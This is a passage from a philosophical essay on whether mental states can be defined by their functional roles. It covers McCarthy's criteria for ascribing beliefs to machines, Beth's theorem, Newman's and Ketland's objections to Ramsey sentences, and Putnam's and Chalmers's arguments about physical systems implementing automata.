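Most of Lewis's platitudes describe what tends to cause what, while most of McCarthy's criteria describe how a reasonable believer would think and act. For example, the platitude that people tend to draw simple conclusions from what they believe is a claim about believers, and it is false of any state that never leads to new beliefs. McCarthy instead counts a belief predicate as better if it includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs it ascribes. A thermostat draws no conclusions, which under McCarthy's definition counts against ascribing beliefs to it but doesn't rule out doing so.

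Lewis also allowed some looseness, since he required only that most platitudes be true and that the realizer be near enough. But he had no way to choose between two realizers that fit equally well, and McCarthy's economy criterion is meant to provide one. Stated exactly, B is economical only if no smaller belief predicate accounts for as much of what the machine does. This is a statement about all the other belief predicates, and Lewis's platitudes include no statement of that kind.

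Functionalists usually give belief and desire a variable each and define them together. McCarthy used only B, because he counted goals as beliefs.

Lewis's emphasis on causes explains why his method can lead to identities and McCarthy's doesn't. The realizer of pain has to cause wincing, so a physiologist can look for it and discover that pain is a certain brain state. McCarthy's B is a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a sentence. It classifies the machine's states, which have effects, but the set itself causes nothing.

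### Can we reduce second-order definitions to first-order ones?

McCarthy hoped for a theorem that some second-order definitions do not reduce to first-order ones. Two results about definitions are relevant, both for theories in first-order logic, which quantifies over individual things but not over predicates.

The first is the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa's method for showing that a theory does not define a term. We look for two interpretations that make the theory true and agree on everything except that term. In the earlier example, a predicate that ascribes the belief in every refusing state and one that never ascribes it both fit the single criterion, so no definition of the belief in terms of refusals follows from that criterion.

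The second is a theorem of the Dutch logician Evert Beth, which works in the opposite direction. Suppose β is first-order and implies that any two good predicates are the same:

β(W,M,B) & β(W,M,B′) ⊢ ∀s∀p (B(s,p) ↔ B′(s,p)).

The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. According to Beth's theorem, there is then a first-order formula D that does not contain B and for which

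β(W,M,B) ⊢ ∀s∀p (B(s,p) ↔ D(W,M,s,p)).

For example, we can add a second criterion, that if the system does *not* believe Ann's quota is used up, it runs her job. Neither criterion defines the belief on its own. But the system never both runs and refuses a job, so together they imply that the system believes her quota is used up if and only if it refuses her job.

D is a general first-order definition of belief, which McCarthy thought impossible. Yet he also expected that we would almost never find two good predicates for one machine. If the final version of β were first-order and guaranteed a single good predicate, a first-order definition would have to exist.

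Bealer used Beth's theorem against functionalism. Functionalists typically deny that we can define mental terms directly in physical terms, but claim that we can define them by their roles. Bealer showed that if a first-order theory proves a role-based definition of its mental terms correct, it also proves a direct definition correct, which would make the role-based definition unnecessary.

One way to avoid this result is to claim uniqueness only as a matter of fact. Beth's theorem applies only if the criteria themselves rule out a second good predicate in every possible case. Lewis hoped that a good theory would in fact have a single realizer. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he also accepted that his definitions do not follow from the theory's postulate, but he thought that whoever proposes the theory implicitly asserts the definitions too. McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms suggests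 that he also expected uniqueness in practice, without a proof.

Arithmetic shows that uniqueness isn't enough for a first-order definition. The usual rules for addition are that x plus zero is x, and that x plus the number after y is the number after the sum of x and y. Only one operation on the natural numbers obeys both rules, so we can define addition as that operation. But as Bealer notes, no first-order formula that mentions only zero and "the number after" defines addition.

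Another way to avoid the result depends on McCarthy's own rule, which can give a definite answer even when many predicates fit. Gottlob Frege defined "ancestor" with a rule of this kind. His definition uses every relation that meets two conditions. Parents have it to their children, and if A has it to B, then A's parents also have it to B. Many relations meet both conditions, including one that everybody has to everybody. Your ancestors are the people who have *all* these relations to you. No first-order formula using only "parent" is equivalent to this definition.

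A strict version of McCarthy's criterion about consequences would work the same way. Suppose B had to include every sentence in a machine's memory and every obvious consequence of the sentences in B. By the rule about agreement, the machine would then believe exactly the sentences we can reach from its memory by a chain of obvious steps.

The economy criterion also makes Beth's theorem inapplicable to β, because it compares B with all smaller predicates and so is not first-order. McCarthy said he hoped to formalize his ideas along the lines of two papers. One of them was on circumscription, a method for keeping the set of things that satisfy a predicate as small as the known facts allow.

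McCarthy was therefore right that some second-order definitions do not reduce to first-order ones, but the examples show this only for a particular vocabulary. If we number the people and allow addition and multiplication as well as "parent", we can encode a line of descent as a single number and define "ancestor" by saying that such a number exists. Any theory of computers is likely to include arithmetic. To prove that belief needs a second-order definition, someone would have to state β exactly and specify the vocabulary, and McCarthy did neither.

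Bealer argued that functionalists cannot defend their view by claiming only that their definitions are true in fact. His argument applies to any theory whose subject matter we can arrange in a numbered list using a direct, non-mental definition. He thought psychology was such a theory, since everyone has a place in a single family tree and we can list the sentences they might believe. But he counted Frege's definition of "ancestor", and more complicated definitions built from it, as direct, so even if his argument succeeds, it does not provide first-order definitions in McCarthy's sense.

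### Davidson's artificial man

Davidson used his example of the artificial man to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. McCarthy thought that we could reach one version of this conclusion without Davidson's arguments. We can build a computer from relays, neurons or logic gates, and if we can build a process from one kind of element, we can also build it from the others. We therefore can't determine from physics which information processes exist, and computer science, like psychology, does not reduce to physics.

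Davidson's argument has two parts, which bear differently on β. The first is that two events that differ mentally must also differ physically, but the physical difference need not be the same in every pair. This is a good reason to doubt that we can find one physical feature common to everyone who has a certain belief. It does not count against β, because physically different machines can meet the same criteria. For this part, McCarthy is right that Davidson's argument applies only to first-order definitions.

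The second part is that when we ascribe beliefs to people, we have to treat them as largely consistent and rational, and that nothing in physics corresponds to these standards. β contains such standards in words like "reasonable" and "rational". As long as it includes those words, it isn't a definition in physical terms, and Davidson has no objection to it. But if someone replaced them with exact physical conditions, Davidson could object to the replacements whether or not the definition quantified over predicates. If the resulting criteria were first-order and guaranteed a unique B, Beth's theorem would give us a first-order definition of belief, so any argument that no such definition exists would count equally against the criteria.

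Functionalists could reply by including a term such as "psychologically normal" in their theory and defining it together with the other mental terms. Bealer mentions this reply, though he rejects functionalism. It could work for a standard that is a pattern in how people actually think, but Davidson would deny that standards of rationality are such patterns.

### Beliefs about one's own mental states

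Bealer developed his objection about the belief that one is in pain from a principle that he thought any adequate theory of the mind would include in some form. A person who is in pain and introspects will be aware of being in pain. "In pain" describes the person's condition, but it also describes what the person is aware of. Ramsey's method puts the same variable in both places:

if x has R₁ and R₃, then x has the relation R₄ to the proposition that x has R₁.

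Here R₁ corresponds to pain, R₃ to introspection and R₄ to awareness. Role functionalists let these variables stand for the physical properties and relations that fill the roles. If the firing of certain nerve fibres fills the pain role, it follows that someone who introspects while in pain is aware that those fibres are firing. But people were aware of their pains long before anyone knew about nerve fibres. Bealer added a second principle, that introspection can make us aware only of having mental properties. Nobody is aware by introspection of having corneas, for example. He concluded that R₁ must be the property of being in pain itself, and therefore that we cannot define this property by quantifying over whatever fills its role.

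Bealer did not think Lewis could avoid the argument by identifying pain with the state of the nerves. We are aware of *being in pain*, which for Lewis is the property that humans and Martians share, and the argument applies to that property too.

The philosopher Michael Tooley answered that the definition needs two kinds of variable. The variable should stand for a property when "in pain" describes a cause, and for a concept when it describes what someone is aware of. The firing of the fibres can then cause the awareness without being what the awareness is about. In *The self-consciousness argument*, Bealer (2001) objected that Tooley's definitions are not reductive, and so lose the materialist account of the mind that attracted people to functionalism. He had already argued in 1997 that a theory with concepts must still fix which property each one is a concept of, and that the original problem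 returns there.

McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, proposed that to believe one is in pain is to believe that one has *some* physical property that plays the pain role. Explaining that role seems to require the whole theory of the mind. But this belief is part of that theory, so we would have to state the theory inside one of its own clauses, then again inside that statement, without end. McCullagh avoided the regress by using a smaller theory, which leaves out every clause in which one mental term occurs inside another. We can identify pain by the role it might play in a gerbil, which has no thoughts about its own thoughts, without knowing everything pain does in us.

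McCullagh admitted that his proposal seems to credit ordinary people with the philosophical idea of a functional role. He argued in its defence that, if functionalism is true, the belief he describes is at least true of exactly the creatures that are in pain. Bealer replied in *Fregean equivocation and ramsification on sparse theories* that definitions based on such reduced theories face a new family of counterexamples. In *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, Båve (2017) accepted Bealer's argument against standard versions of functionalism but thought it failed against versions that do not take the content of "pain" to be the property of being in pain.

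The objection does not apply to the thermostat or the quota program, since neither has beliefs about its own beliefs. It could apply to McCarthy's imagined machine that believes it doesn't know how to fly to Boston. His restriction on the language L doesn't help here, because it removes paradoxical sentences such as "I do not believe this sentence" but keeps ordinary sentences about one's own beliefs. If L contained no mental words, it would resemble McCullagh's smaller theory, but then no machine could have introspective beliefs, and a trip-planning program could have no beliefs about what travel agents know.

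McCarthy does get some protection from treating the objects of belief as sentences. The sentence "I believe that Ann is over quota" is then just a string of words, and replacing belief with a variable in β does not affect the word "believe" inside it. We can even write a criterion that connects introspective beliefs with ordinary ones:

B(s, "I believe that Ann is over quota") → B(s, "Ann is over quota").

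This compares what B ascribes for two sentences, and no voltage pattern becomes part of what the machine believes.

But we still have to say what "believe" means in the first sentence. Bealer pressed this question against functionalists who think that people have sentences in their heads. Suppose these functionalists hold that the internal word for belief means belief because people's beliefs cause them to use it. To identify those beliefs, the functionalists need to know what the internal sentences mean, and some of those sentences contain the word they are trying to explain. McCarthy can answer that L is our own language, in which "believe" has its usual meaning. This is enough if β only spells out a concept we already have, but not if β is supposed to define belief in purely physical terms.

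McCarthy had come to prefer propositions to sentences, and Bealer's objection applies more directly to propositions. Bealer can take the proposition that one believes something and ask which relation it is about. McCarthy might well have given an answer like Tooley's, since he had begun to develop a theory in which the concept of a thing is a separate object from the thing.

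## Newman's objection that structure alone says almost nothing

A Ramsey sentence keeps a theory's old terms and replaces the new ones with variables, so how informative it is depends on which terms it keeps. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell's view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) would keep hardly any. He thought that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of the outside events that cause them.

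The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman replied in a talk that December, published the following April as *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman 1928). He compared what we can know of the outside world, on Russell's view, to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description. He found the view attractive, but argued that if we knew only the world's structure, we would know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

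### Any four things will do

Newman used Russell's own definition of structure. Two collections, each with a relation among its members, have the same structure if we can match their members one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know one another. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line when those people know one another, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

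A small theory about four events might say that a pain (A) causes someone to pull a hand away (λ), shout (μ) and say that it hurts (ν). In this structure, A is related to each of the other three events and there are no other links. The claim that *some* relation gives the four events this structure is true, but it would be true whatever A caused. For example, the relation "the first has a Latin letter as its name and the second has a Greek one" holds between A and each of the others, and between no other pair. Newman's own version used "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which, unlike causation, holds in both directions.

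Four spoons also have this structure. We can choose one spoon and list the three pairs it forms with the others. By Russell's definition, any list of pairs is a relation, and this one has the right structure. Other lists would arrange the same spoons in a chain or a ring. Any four things have every structure that four things can have, so if we learn only that they have one of these structures, we learn only that there are four of them.

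Newman considered the reply that we should count only "real" relations, and that a list of pairs is a "fictitious" one because its members have nothing in common except being on the list. He answered that the relation between letters is not fictitious in this sense, and that we can always construct others like it. He also rejected counting only "important" relations. If all we know about two relations is which things they hold between, he could see no way to tell which is more important unless importance were one of the basic qualities of the world, which he thought absurd.

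Newman's own solution was to admit that we know one relation directly, which he called "causal proximity". He thought we could then infer the structure that *this* relation gives to events we do not perceive. That claim is informative, but it gives up the idea that we know only structure. Russell answered Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text, so how Russell saw the objection is still disputed.

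### Ketland's theorem

Ramsey sentences usually keep some words for things we can observe, so their content can't reduce to a claim about how many things exist. The philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman nevertheless extended Newman's argument to them in 1985. Ketland proved a corrected version of their claim in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004). He showed that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that matches all the observable facts and contains the right number of unobserved things. A model is a collection of things and relations of which the theory is true.

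Suppose our theory is that every injury causes a pain of its own, and that this pain causes a wince soon after the injury. "Injury", "wince" and "soon after" describe what we can observe. We replace "pain" with a variable Z. We replace "causes" with Y₁ where an injury causes a pain, and with Y₂ where a pain causes a wince.

Ned bangs his elbow on Monday and his knee on Tuesday, and winces each time. Let us pretend that the only unobserved events in him are two stomach gurgles, which have nothing to do with his injuries. The Ramsey sentence is still true of him if Z contains the two gurgles and the relations contain these pairs:

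| In the theory | In Ned |
|---|---|
| Monday's injury causes the first pain | Y₁ contains (Monday's injury, first gurgle) |
| the first pain causes Monday's wince | Y₂ contains (first gurgle, Monday's wince) |
| Tuesday's injury causes the second pain | Y₁ contains (Tuesday's injury, second gurgle) |
| the second pain causes Tuesday's wince | Y₂ contains (second gurgle, Tuesday's wince) |

The sentence amounts only to the claim that every injury is soon followed by a wince and that there are at least as many unobserved events as injuries.

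To state the theorem exactly, Ketland divides the world into observable things, D_O, and unobservable things, D_T. The relations O hold among observable things, T among unobservable things, and the "mixed" relations M between the two. If Θ(O,M,T) is the theory, its Ramsey sentence is ∃Y∃Z Θ(O,Y,Z). A model of Θ has domains D₁ and D₂ and relations R_O, R_M and R_T. It is empirically correct if D₁ with R_O has the same structure as D_O with O. The theorem is:

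∃Y∃Z Θ(O,Y,Z) is true if and only if Θ has a full, empirically correct model in which D₂ has as many members as D_T.

"Full" means that every set of things counts as a property and every set of pairs as a relation, apart from the division into three kinds.

One half of the proof is easy. If the Ramsey sentence is true, then the real world, with whatever relations make the sentence true, is a model of the required kind. For the other half, suppose that we have such a model. Because it is empirically correct, there is a one-to-one match φ between D₁ and D_O that preserves the observable relations. Because the numbers are equal, there is also a one-to-one match ψ between D₂ and D_T. We use these to copy the model's other relations into the world:

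M* = {(φ(x), ψ(y)) : (x,y) is in R_M}

T* = {ψ(y) : y is in R_T}

Here x and y can each stand for several things at once. The world with the relations O, M* and T* has the same structure as the model, so Θ is true of it. Some relations therefore make Θ true, which is all the Ramsey sentence requires. In Ned's case, ψ matches the two pains with the two gurgles.

Ketland showed that Demopoulos and Friedman's argument needs slightly more than their two assumptions, that the theory is consistent and that all its observational consequences are true. His example comes from arithmetic, with numbers as the observable things and a truth predicate as the theoretical term. The theory implies that 0 lacks a certain property, that 1 lacks it, and so on for each number, but it also implies that some number has it. All its consequences about arithmetic alone are true, yet it has no model that contains just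 the ordinary numbers. Ketland thought that a real scientific example would presumably depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things. A person or a computer receives only finitely many inputs, so this correction is little help to functionalists.

Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replied that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. This is a good answer to the claim that a Ramsey sentence specifies only how many objects there are. But it doesn't answer Ketland, whose theorem already allows for observation and shows that, beyond its observational content, a Ramsey sentence specifies only the number of objects.

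### From functionalism to behaviourism

To apply the theorem to minds, we treat stimuli and movements as observable, mental states as unobserved, and the causal links between the two groups as mixed relations. The Ramsey sentence of common-sense psychology is then true of a person exactly when psychology has a model that fits the person's behaviour and has the right number of mental states. Functionalism would amount to behaviourism plus a claim about the number of mental states, which behaviourists did not need. Lewis's perfect actor, who pretends all his life to have an experience, would satisfy the sentence as long as he had enough internal states.

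Lewis's own sentence also requires a unique realizer, which the theorem does not cover. One might try to extend the result by mathematical induction, starting with the simplest theory and adding one piece at a time. Suppose the simplest theory is that a pricked finger causes pain, and pain causes a cry of "ouch". If we replace "pain" and both causal links with variables, we get a sentence we could also have got from a theory of discomfort or of reflexes. So it seems to contain only what those theories share, which is the prick, the cry and one thing between them. An extra stimulus or response adds only observable content, and an extra mental state adds only one more thing. On this argument, no such sentence, however long, contains more than behaviour and the number of other things.

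This is not a complete proof, since it gives examples of alternative theories without showing formally that there must always be some. It also leaves out the effect of uniqueness. Lewis's sentence requires exactly one thing to fit between the prick and the cry, so if pain, discomfort and a reflex all fit, the sentence is false rather than trivially true.

That is no better for Lewis. We could have found another realizer by matching Ned's first gurgle with Tuesday's injury and wince, and his second with Monday's. If every set of pairs counts as a relation, most theories will have several realizers or none, and under Lewis's original rule their terms will then name nothing.

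There are exceptions, in which the observable facts determine what the new terms apply to. *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) gives the example of a theory that says a thing is red if and only if it is made of "scarlatineal particles", and blue if and only if it is made of "azurean" ones. Once we know which things are red and which blue, there is only one way to assign the particles, so the Ramsey sentence loses nothing. But Beth's theorem guarantees that a first-order theory of this kind also explicitly defines its new terms in observational words. For mental terms, that would be logical behaviourism. So if a functionalist keeps only the words for stimuli and movements, mental terms usually either describe behaviour or name nothing. To avoid this, the functionalist has to reject one of the theorem's premises.

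### Keeping "causes" fixed

The most doubtful premise is that the mixed relations should be replaced with variables. Ketland wrote that he had seen no explicit discussion of whether to do this, and replaced them "pending further clarification". He also admitted that his framework splits many ordinary relations into three. For example, "causes" would keep its meaning when an injury causes a shout, but we would have to replace it with a variable when an injury causes a brain event or one brain event causes another.

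Lewis counted "causes" as an old term and kept its meaning fixed. Ned's gurgles did not cause his winces, so they do not realize the theory. Pairing pains with gurgles on a list does not make the gurgles cause anything. Lewis predicted this trouble in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. He wrote that he would not be surprised if someone who tried to interpret theoretical terms in a purely observational language found too many realizers, but "his project and his troubles are not mine".

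In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, Melia and Saatsi (2006) gave the same defence of structural realists, who think that science gives us knowledge of the structure of the unobservable world. They argued that nothing forces structural realists to replace mixed predicates, but they also thought that related versions of Newman's objection would soon return. *Ramsey equivalence* explains that they return because we can count the mixed words among the fixed ones and prove the theorem again. The Ramsey sentence is then true exactly when the theory has a model that is right about everything we can express in the fixed words and has the right number of things.

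This may disappoint a realist about physics, because the sentence still can't distinguish two possibilities that differ only in their purely theoretical properties. But it is close to what a functionalist wanted. A claim about which inner events cause which others, and which of them cause movements, is much more than a claim about behaviour, and it is false of Ned. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II*, a 2013 blog post, claims that Newman's conclusion survives various changes to the definitions. After this change, however, any conclusion that survives no longer makes functionalism a kind of behaviourism.

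Newman pointed out a problem with keeping "causes" fixed. We presumably learn about causal proximity from pairs of perceptions, but we need a concept of it general enough to cover events nobody perceives. This was serious for Russell, because in his theory the events were outside all experience. It is less serious for Lewis, who expected physiologists to find the states that fill the mental roles. A critic could still demand a theory of causation and try to replace "causes" in that theory too. Lewis would answer that we can understand an old term without knowing how to analyse it.

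### Natural properties

Fixing the meaning of "causes" does not give us a unique realizer. Suppose Ned has an ordinary nervous system, and two successive stages of brain activity both fit the causal role of pain. If every set of events counts as a state, pain could be the set of all his first-stage events, the set of all his second-stage events, or a mixture that contains Monday's first stage and Tuesday's second. With ten injuries, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one stage for each.

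The mixtures look like cheating, and a distinction Lewis drew later explains why. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he separated natural properties from the huge number that correspond to arbitrary sets. Dorr and Hawthorne give an example in *Naturalness*: for Lewis, negative charge is a far more natural property than the one shared by everything that either has a negative charge or belongs to a spoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his complaint that, in the broad sense of "property", "Almost all properties are causally irrelevant". He used natural properties in his accounts of laws, causation, events and mental content.

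A functionalist can therefore require the variables to stand for natural properties and relations. This requirement excludes the relation between letters, the lists of spoons and the 1,022 mixtures. Both stages of brain activity still satisfy it, so we would need further platitudes to choose between them.

Newman had rejected this kind of restriction, and Stathis Psillos later made a similar objection, which *Ramsey equivalence* quotes. Psillos argued that we have to know something beyond structure to say which relations are natural. This is a strong objection to Russell, who claimed that we know only the structure of the outside world, but functionalists never claimed that we know only the structure of brains.

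Their difficulty is deciding how natural a property has to be. A brain state involves an enormous number of particles and is far less simple than charge. If we allowed only perfectly natural properties, we would probably exclude pain.

A strict limit also has odd consequences for theories that differ only in their choice of words. In a version of an example from *Ramsey equivalence*, one psychologist claims that some creature is awake, and another claims that some creature is not asleep. If "asleep" means "not awake", they agree. Their Ramsey sentences are "there is a property that some creature has" and "there is a property that some creature lacks". Suppose the variables may stand for only one property, and every creature has it. Then the first sentence is true and the second is false, although the psychologists made the same claim.

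We can repair this by admitting any property definable from the natural ones, such as the property of not being awake. But this may also readmit the arbitrary sets. If we have names for individual events, we can define a mixture by listing its members, as Newman did with his four objects. Even if we allow only general descriptions, we can often identify the same events by when they happened. "A first-stage event on Monday or a second-stage event on Tuesday" defines one of Ned's mixtures, provided that dates count as general descriptions. Melia and Saatsi considered the restriction to general, or "qualitative", properties and thought it too weak to block Newman's argument.

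The restriction probably has to be a matter of degree, so that a property with a short definition in natural terms counts for more than one with a long definition. Lewis already accepted a vague boundary between an imperfect realizer and no realizer. He could accept another here, but whether "pain" has a unique realizer would then depend partly on how we measure naturalness.

### Laws and the word "because"

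Melia and Saatsi concluded that the best reply was to add intensional operators to the theory, such as "because" and "it is a law that". The truth of a sentence containing one of these can depend on more than which things actually have which properties. Lewis had allowed the same expressions among his old terms. If we add that it is *a law* that a wince follows every pain, Ned's gurgles no longer fit, because no law connects gurgles with winces, even though he winced near the time of two of them.

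One rejoinder is that we can repeat the copying in every situation that the laws of nature allow. Suppose it is a law that creatures like Ned wince soon after every injury. In each possible situation, we put enough unobserved events in Z. The members of Z might be gurgles in one situation and heartbeats in another, but we can always pair them with the right injuries and winces. It is then a law that everything in Z is paired with a wince. The new Ramsey sentence amounts to a law about injuries and winces and a claim about how many unobserved events each possible situation contains. This resembles a behaviourist's account of dispositions.

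We can block the rejoinder only by denying that such a Z is a genuine property, which again relies on natural properties, so laws alone don't help much. Causal claims about particular events are harder to evade, because a gurgle either caused a certain wince or did not, whatever set we put it in. The functionalist's best defence is to keep the meaning of "causes" fixed and use naturalness to choose among the states that have the right causes and effects. These two parts of the defence are not fully independent, since Lewis also used natural properties in his account of causation.

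### What the objection means for β

McCarthy's belief predicate, a set of pairs of states and sentences, is the kind of relation whose existence Newman considered trivial. The imaginary quota program has three states, so with only three sentences there are nine pairs and 2⁹ = 512 belief predicates. All of them exist, including one that ascribes "the quota is used up" only when the user has two runs left. We therefore learn nothing about a machine from the fact that it has a belief predicate, and the definition's content depends entirely on the criteria in β.

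We can test the criteria by copying a good predicate onto the wrong machine. A simple traffic light also has three states, so we can match green to S2, amber to S1 and red to S0. Under the copied predicate, the light believes "the user has two runs left" when green, "the user has one run left" when amber, and "the quota is used up" when red. These beliefs are as consistent as before, and they include as many of their own consequences. But the light comes to believe that the user has one run left although nobody has run a job, and its belief about the quota does not explain any refusal.

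The seven criteria therefore differ in how much they tell us about a machine:

| Criterion | Can any machine meet it, given enough states? | What ties B to the machine or the world |
|---|---|---|
| obvious consequences | yes | nothing, since it compares sentences with one another |
| reasonable change | yes, if its beliefs never change | new beliefs that come from observations or communications |
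| consistency | yes | nothing |
| action towards goals | yes, but only with contrived goals | outputs and internal changes |
| assertions | only if it asserts nothing, or if we ascribe a goal of lying | outputs and what they mean |
| introspection | yes | nothing, as McCarthy states it |
| economy | yes, with a predicate that ascribes nothing | the behaviour and state changes that B has to account for |

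The empty predicate, which ascribes no beliefs, scores well on the criteria of consequences, change, consistency and economy for every machine. We need to ascribe beliefs only when the machine does something that beliefs would explain. The criterion about goals is therefore the main constraint on ascribing beliefs.

That criterion is easier to meet than it looks, because B also ascribes the goals. We could give the traffic light a new goal in each state, such as "It would be good if I turned amber" and then "It would be good if I turned red". The light would always do what it believes will achieve its goals, but the ascription would explain nothing. By contrast, the single goal of keeping everyone within quota, together with beliefs about how much each person has used, can explain how a time-sharing system treats a thousand users.

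McCarthy has to rely on economy to prefer the second kind of ascription. Economy excludes relations that fit only because we chose them to fit, as natural properties do for Lewis. But McCarthy's exact rule does not apply when a contrived set of goals contains no better set. Only his general preference for few and stable beliefs then counts against the contrived set.

The world W matters too. A drinks machine that gives each person two free drinks a day has the same table as the quota program, with "serve a drink" in place of "run the job". We can match the two machines' states, inputs and outputs perfectly, so the pattern of transitions gives us no reason to ascribe beliefs about drinks to one and beliefs about jobs to the other. The reason has to come from what the machines are connected to. McCarthy leaves room for this by including W in β(W,M,B), as Lewis does by keeping the old terms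 for stimuli and movements.

Ketland's theorem does not apply directly to McCarthy's definition, because B is the definition's only variable. M is fixed, along with its states and the transitions between them, much as "causes" is fixed for Lewis. But these internal facts affect β only where a criterion mentions them, and only two do so explicitly. Under the criterion about goals, B should treat internal changes as changes of belief where that is reasonable, and the economy rule refers to the state changes that B accounts for. Without these clauses, two machines that always responded alike would be assigned the same beliefs, provided that each had enough states to carry them. McCarthy rejected behaviourism, but his definition differs from it mainly because of the word "reasonable" and the undefined phrase "accounts for".

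## The objection that any physical system fits any program

Putnam first formulated functionalism in terms of machine tables, but in 1988 he argued that almost any object has the internal states of almost any program. This mapping argument matches a physical system to a program state by state. It bears on McCarthy's definition because a belief predicate also groups a machine's states, and can in principle group them as freely as Putnam did.

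### Putnam's rock

Consider a program that takes no input and shares a computer between two users, Ann and Ben. It switches every minute between state A, Ann's turn, and state B, Ben's turn, going through ABABABA from 12:00 to 12:07. The program is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table of transitions. Putnam claimed that a rock runs this automaton too. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1996), sets out Putnam's argument before answering it. Applied to this program, the argument has five steps.

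1. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, if we count every physical detail. Putnam's reason was that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object.
2. Let s₁ be the set of total states the rock goes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. These sets don't overlap, because no total state recurs.
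3. Write the program's states beside the rock's.
4. Let a be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let b be the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. Argue that a causes b and b causes a, since the laws of nature and the conditions around the rock determine what it does next.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
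| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The same method works for any other automaton without input. If running some such program were enough to have a mind, every rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

In 1990, John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in less detail. He claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar. On his view, physics alone does not determine what a thing computes, so a computational description depends on an observer.

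### Transitions that did not happen

Some critics object that a and b are arbitrary collections of states. Chalmers did not rely on this objection because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it, although Lewis's natural properties might provide one. He objected instead that a machine runs a program only if it would go on to b if it were in a, however it got there. The fact that b happened to follow a is not enough.

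If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into total states that belong to neither a nor b. Putnam's fifth step deals with such disturbances only by assuming that we also know what will act on the rock during the next minute, but the present state is supposed to lead to the next one without that information.

The rock also has no states corresponding to program states that don't occur during the run. Suppose the program has a third state, C, which it enters after a restart and from which it goes to A. If nobody restarts the program between 12:00 and 12:07, no state of the rock corresponds to C. The rock matches one run of the program, but the program also determines what would happen after a restart.

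Putnam had anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals, and answered that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replied that his conditionals do not require comparing worlds for similarity, because they have to hold in all or nearly all circumstances, as the law of gravity does.

Chalmers then showed that a slightly more complicated rock can meet both objections. It needs a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position it is in. Radioactive decay might provide the clock and a mark on the surface the dial. If [i,j] is the state with the clock at i and the dial at j, we can match the rock to the program with the restart like this:

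| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

The dial is at 1, but if it were at 2, the rock would go from C to A, as the program requires. With a clock that never repeats a state, this method works for every automaton without input. Chalmers accepted the result and concluded that such automata are the wrong model for a mind. They can only follow fixed sequences that end in a cycle, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different. A videotape of someone's life also follows a fixed sequence, so following one is not enough for thinking.

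*Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, does not try to defend Putnam's full conclusion. Chalmers mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's. If we block a connection in an idle part of a system, we change what the system *would* do but nothing that it is doing, and it is hard to believe that this could remove a conscious experience. The worry has less force for belief. To say that a time-sharing system believes Ann's quota is used up is partly to say what it would do if she asked for a run, even if she never asks.

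### Programs with inputs

Putnam argued that anything that gives the right outputs for each input runs an automaton with inputs and outputs, whatever happens inside it. He did not claim that a rock runs the quota program, since a rock does not respond to requests. If he is right, functionalism implies behaviourism, which would also follow from Newman's objection.

Chalmers describes two machines that output 0 whatever number we give them. The first simply outputs 0, while the second first does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime. We would say that only the second tests for primes. Putnam's method matches the simple machine to the prime-tester only for the inputs the simple machine actually received. If its internal states would have followed the same sequence whatever number we gave it, the match fails for other inputs.

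A small addition again restores the match. Suppose the simple machine keeps a list of every number it receives, called an input memory by Chalmers. For each possible list, we work out what state the prime-tester would be in after those inputs. We then group the lists that lead to the same state, and use a dial to provide any states that no list reaches. Every transition is now correct, including those that never happen, so under the definition so far, a machine that outputs 0 and keeps a list is testing for primes.

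Chalmers found this result counterintuitive but thought we have to accept it as long as we describe minds by automata of this kind. Two people who behave alike would then be mentally alike if each carried a dial in their pocket and a video camera to record inputs.

He also gave an argument that doesn't need the cameras. Any two finite-state automata that give the same outputs for the same inputs both implement the same simpler automaton, which also gives those outputs. If only this simpler automaton matters to the mind, it again follows that systems that behave alike have the same mental states. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to say that the detail the simpler automaton leaves out matters, or use a different kind of automaton.

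### Parts that vary independently

Chalmers proposed a different kind. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, [S¹, ..., Sⁿ], each with a finite number of possible values. For each component, a rule determines its next value from the whole previous list and the input. Further rules determine the outputs. A physical system implements the automaton if:

- we can divide the system into separate regions, one for each component
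- we can match the states of each region to the values of its component
- every transition is then correct, for every combination of values and every input.

Suppose a program allows Ann and Ben two runs each per day, and lets Ann use one of Ben's if she has none left. Its state is [Ann's runs left, Ben's runs left], so there are nine possible states. If Ann asks for a run when the state is [0,2], the program has to go to [0,1].

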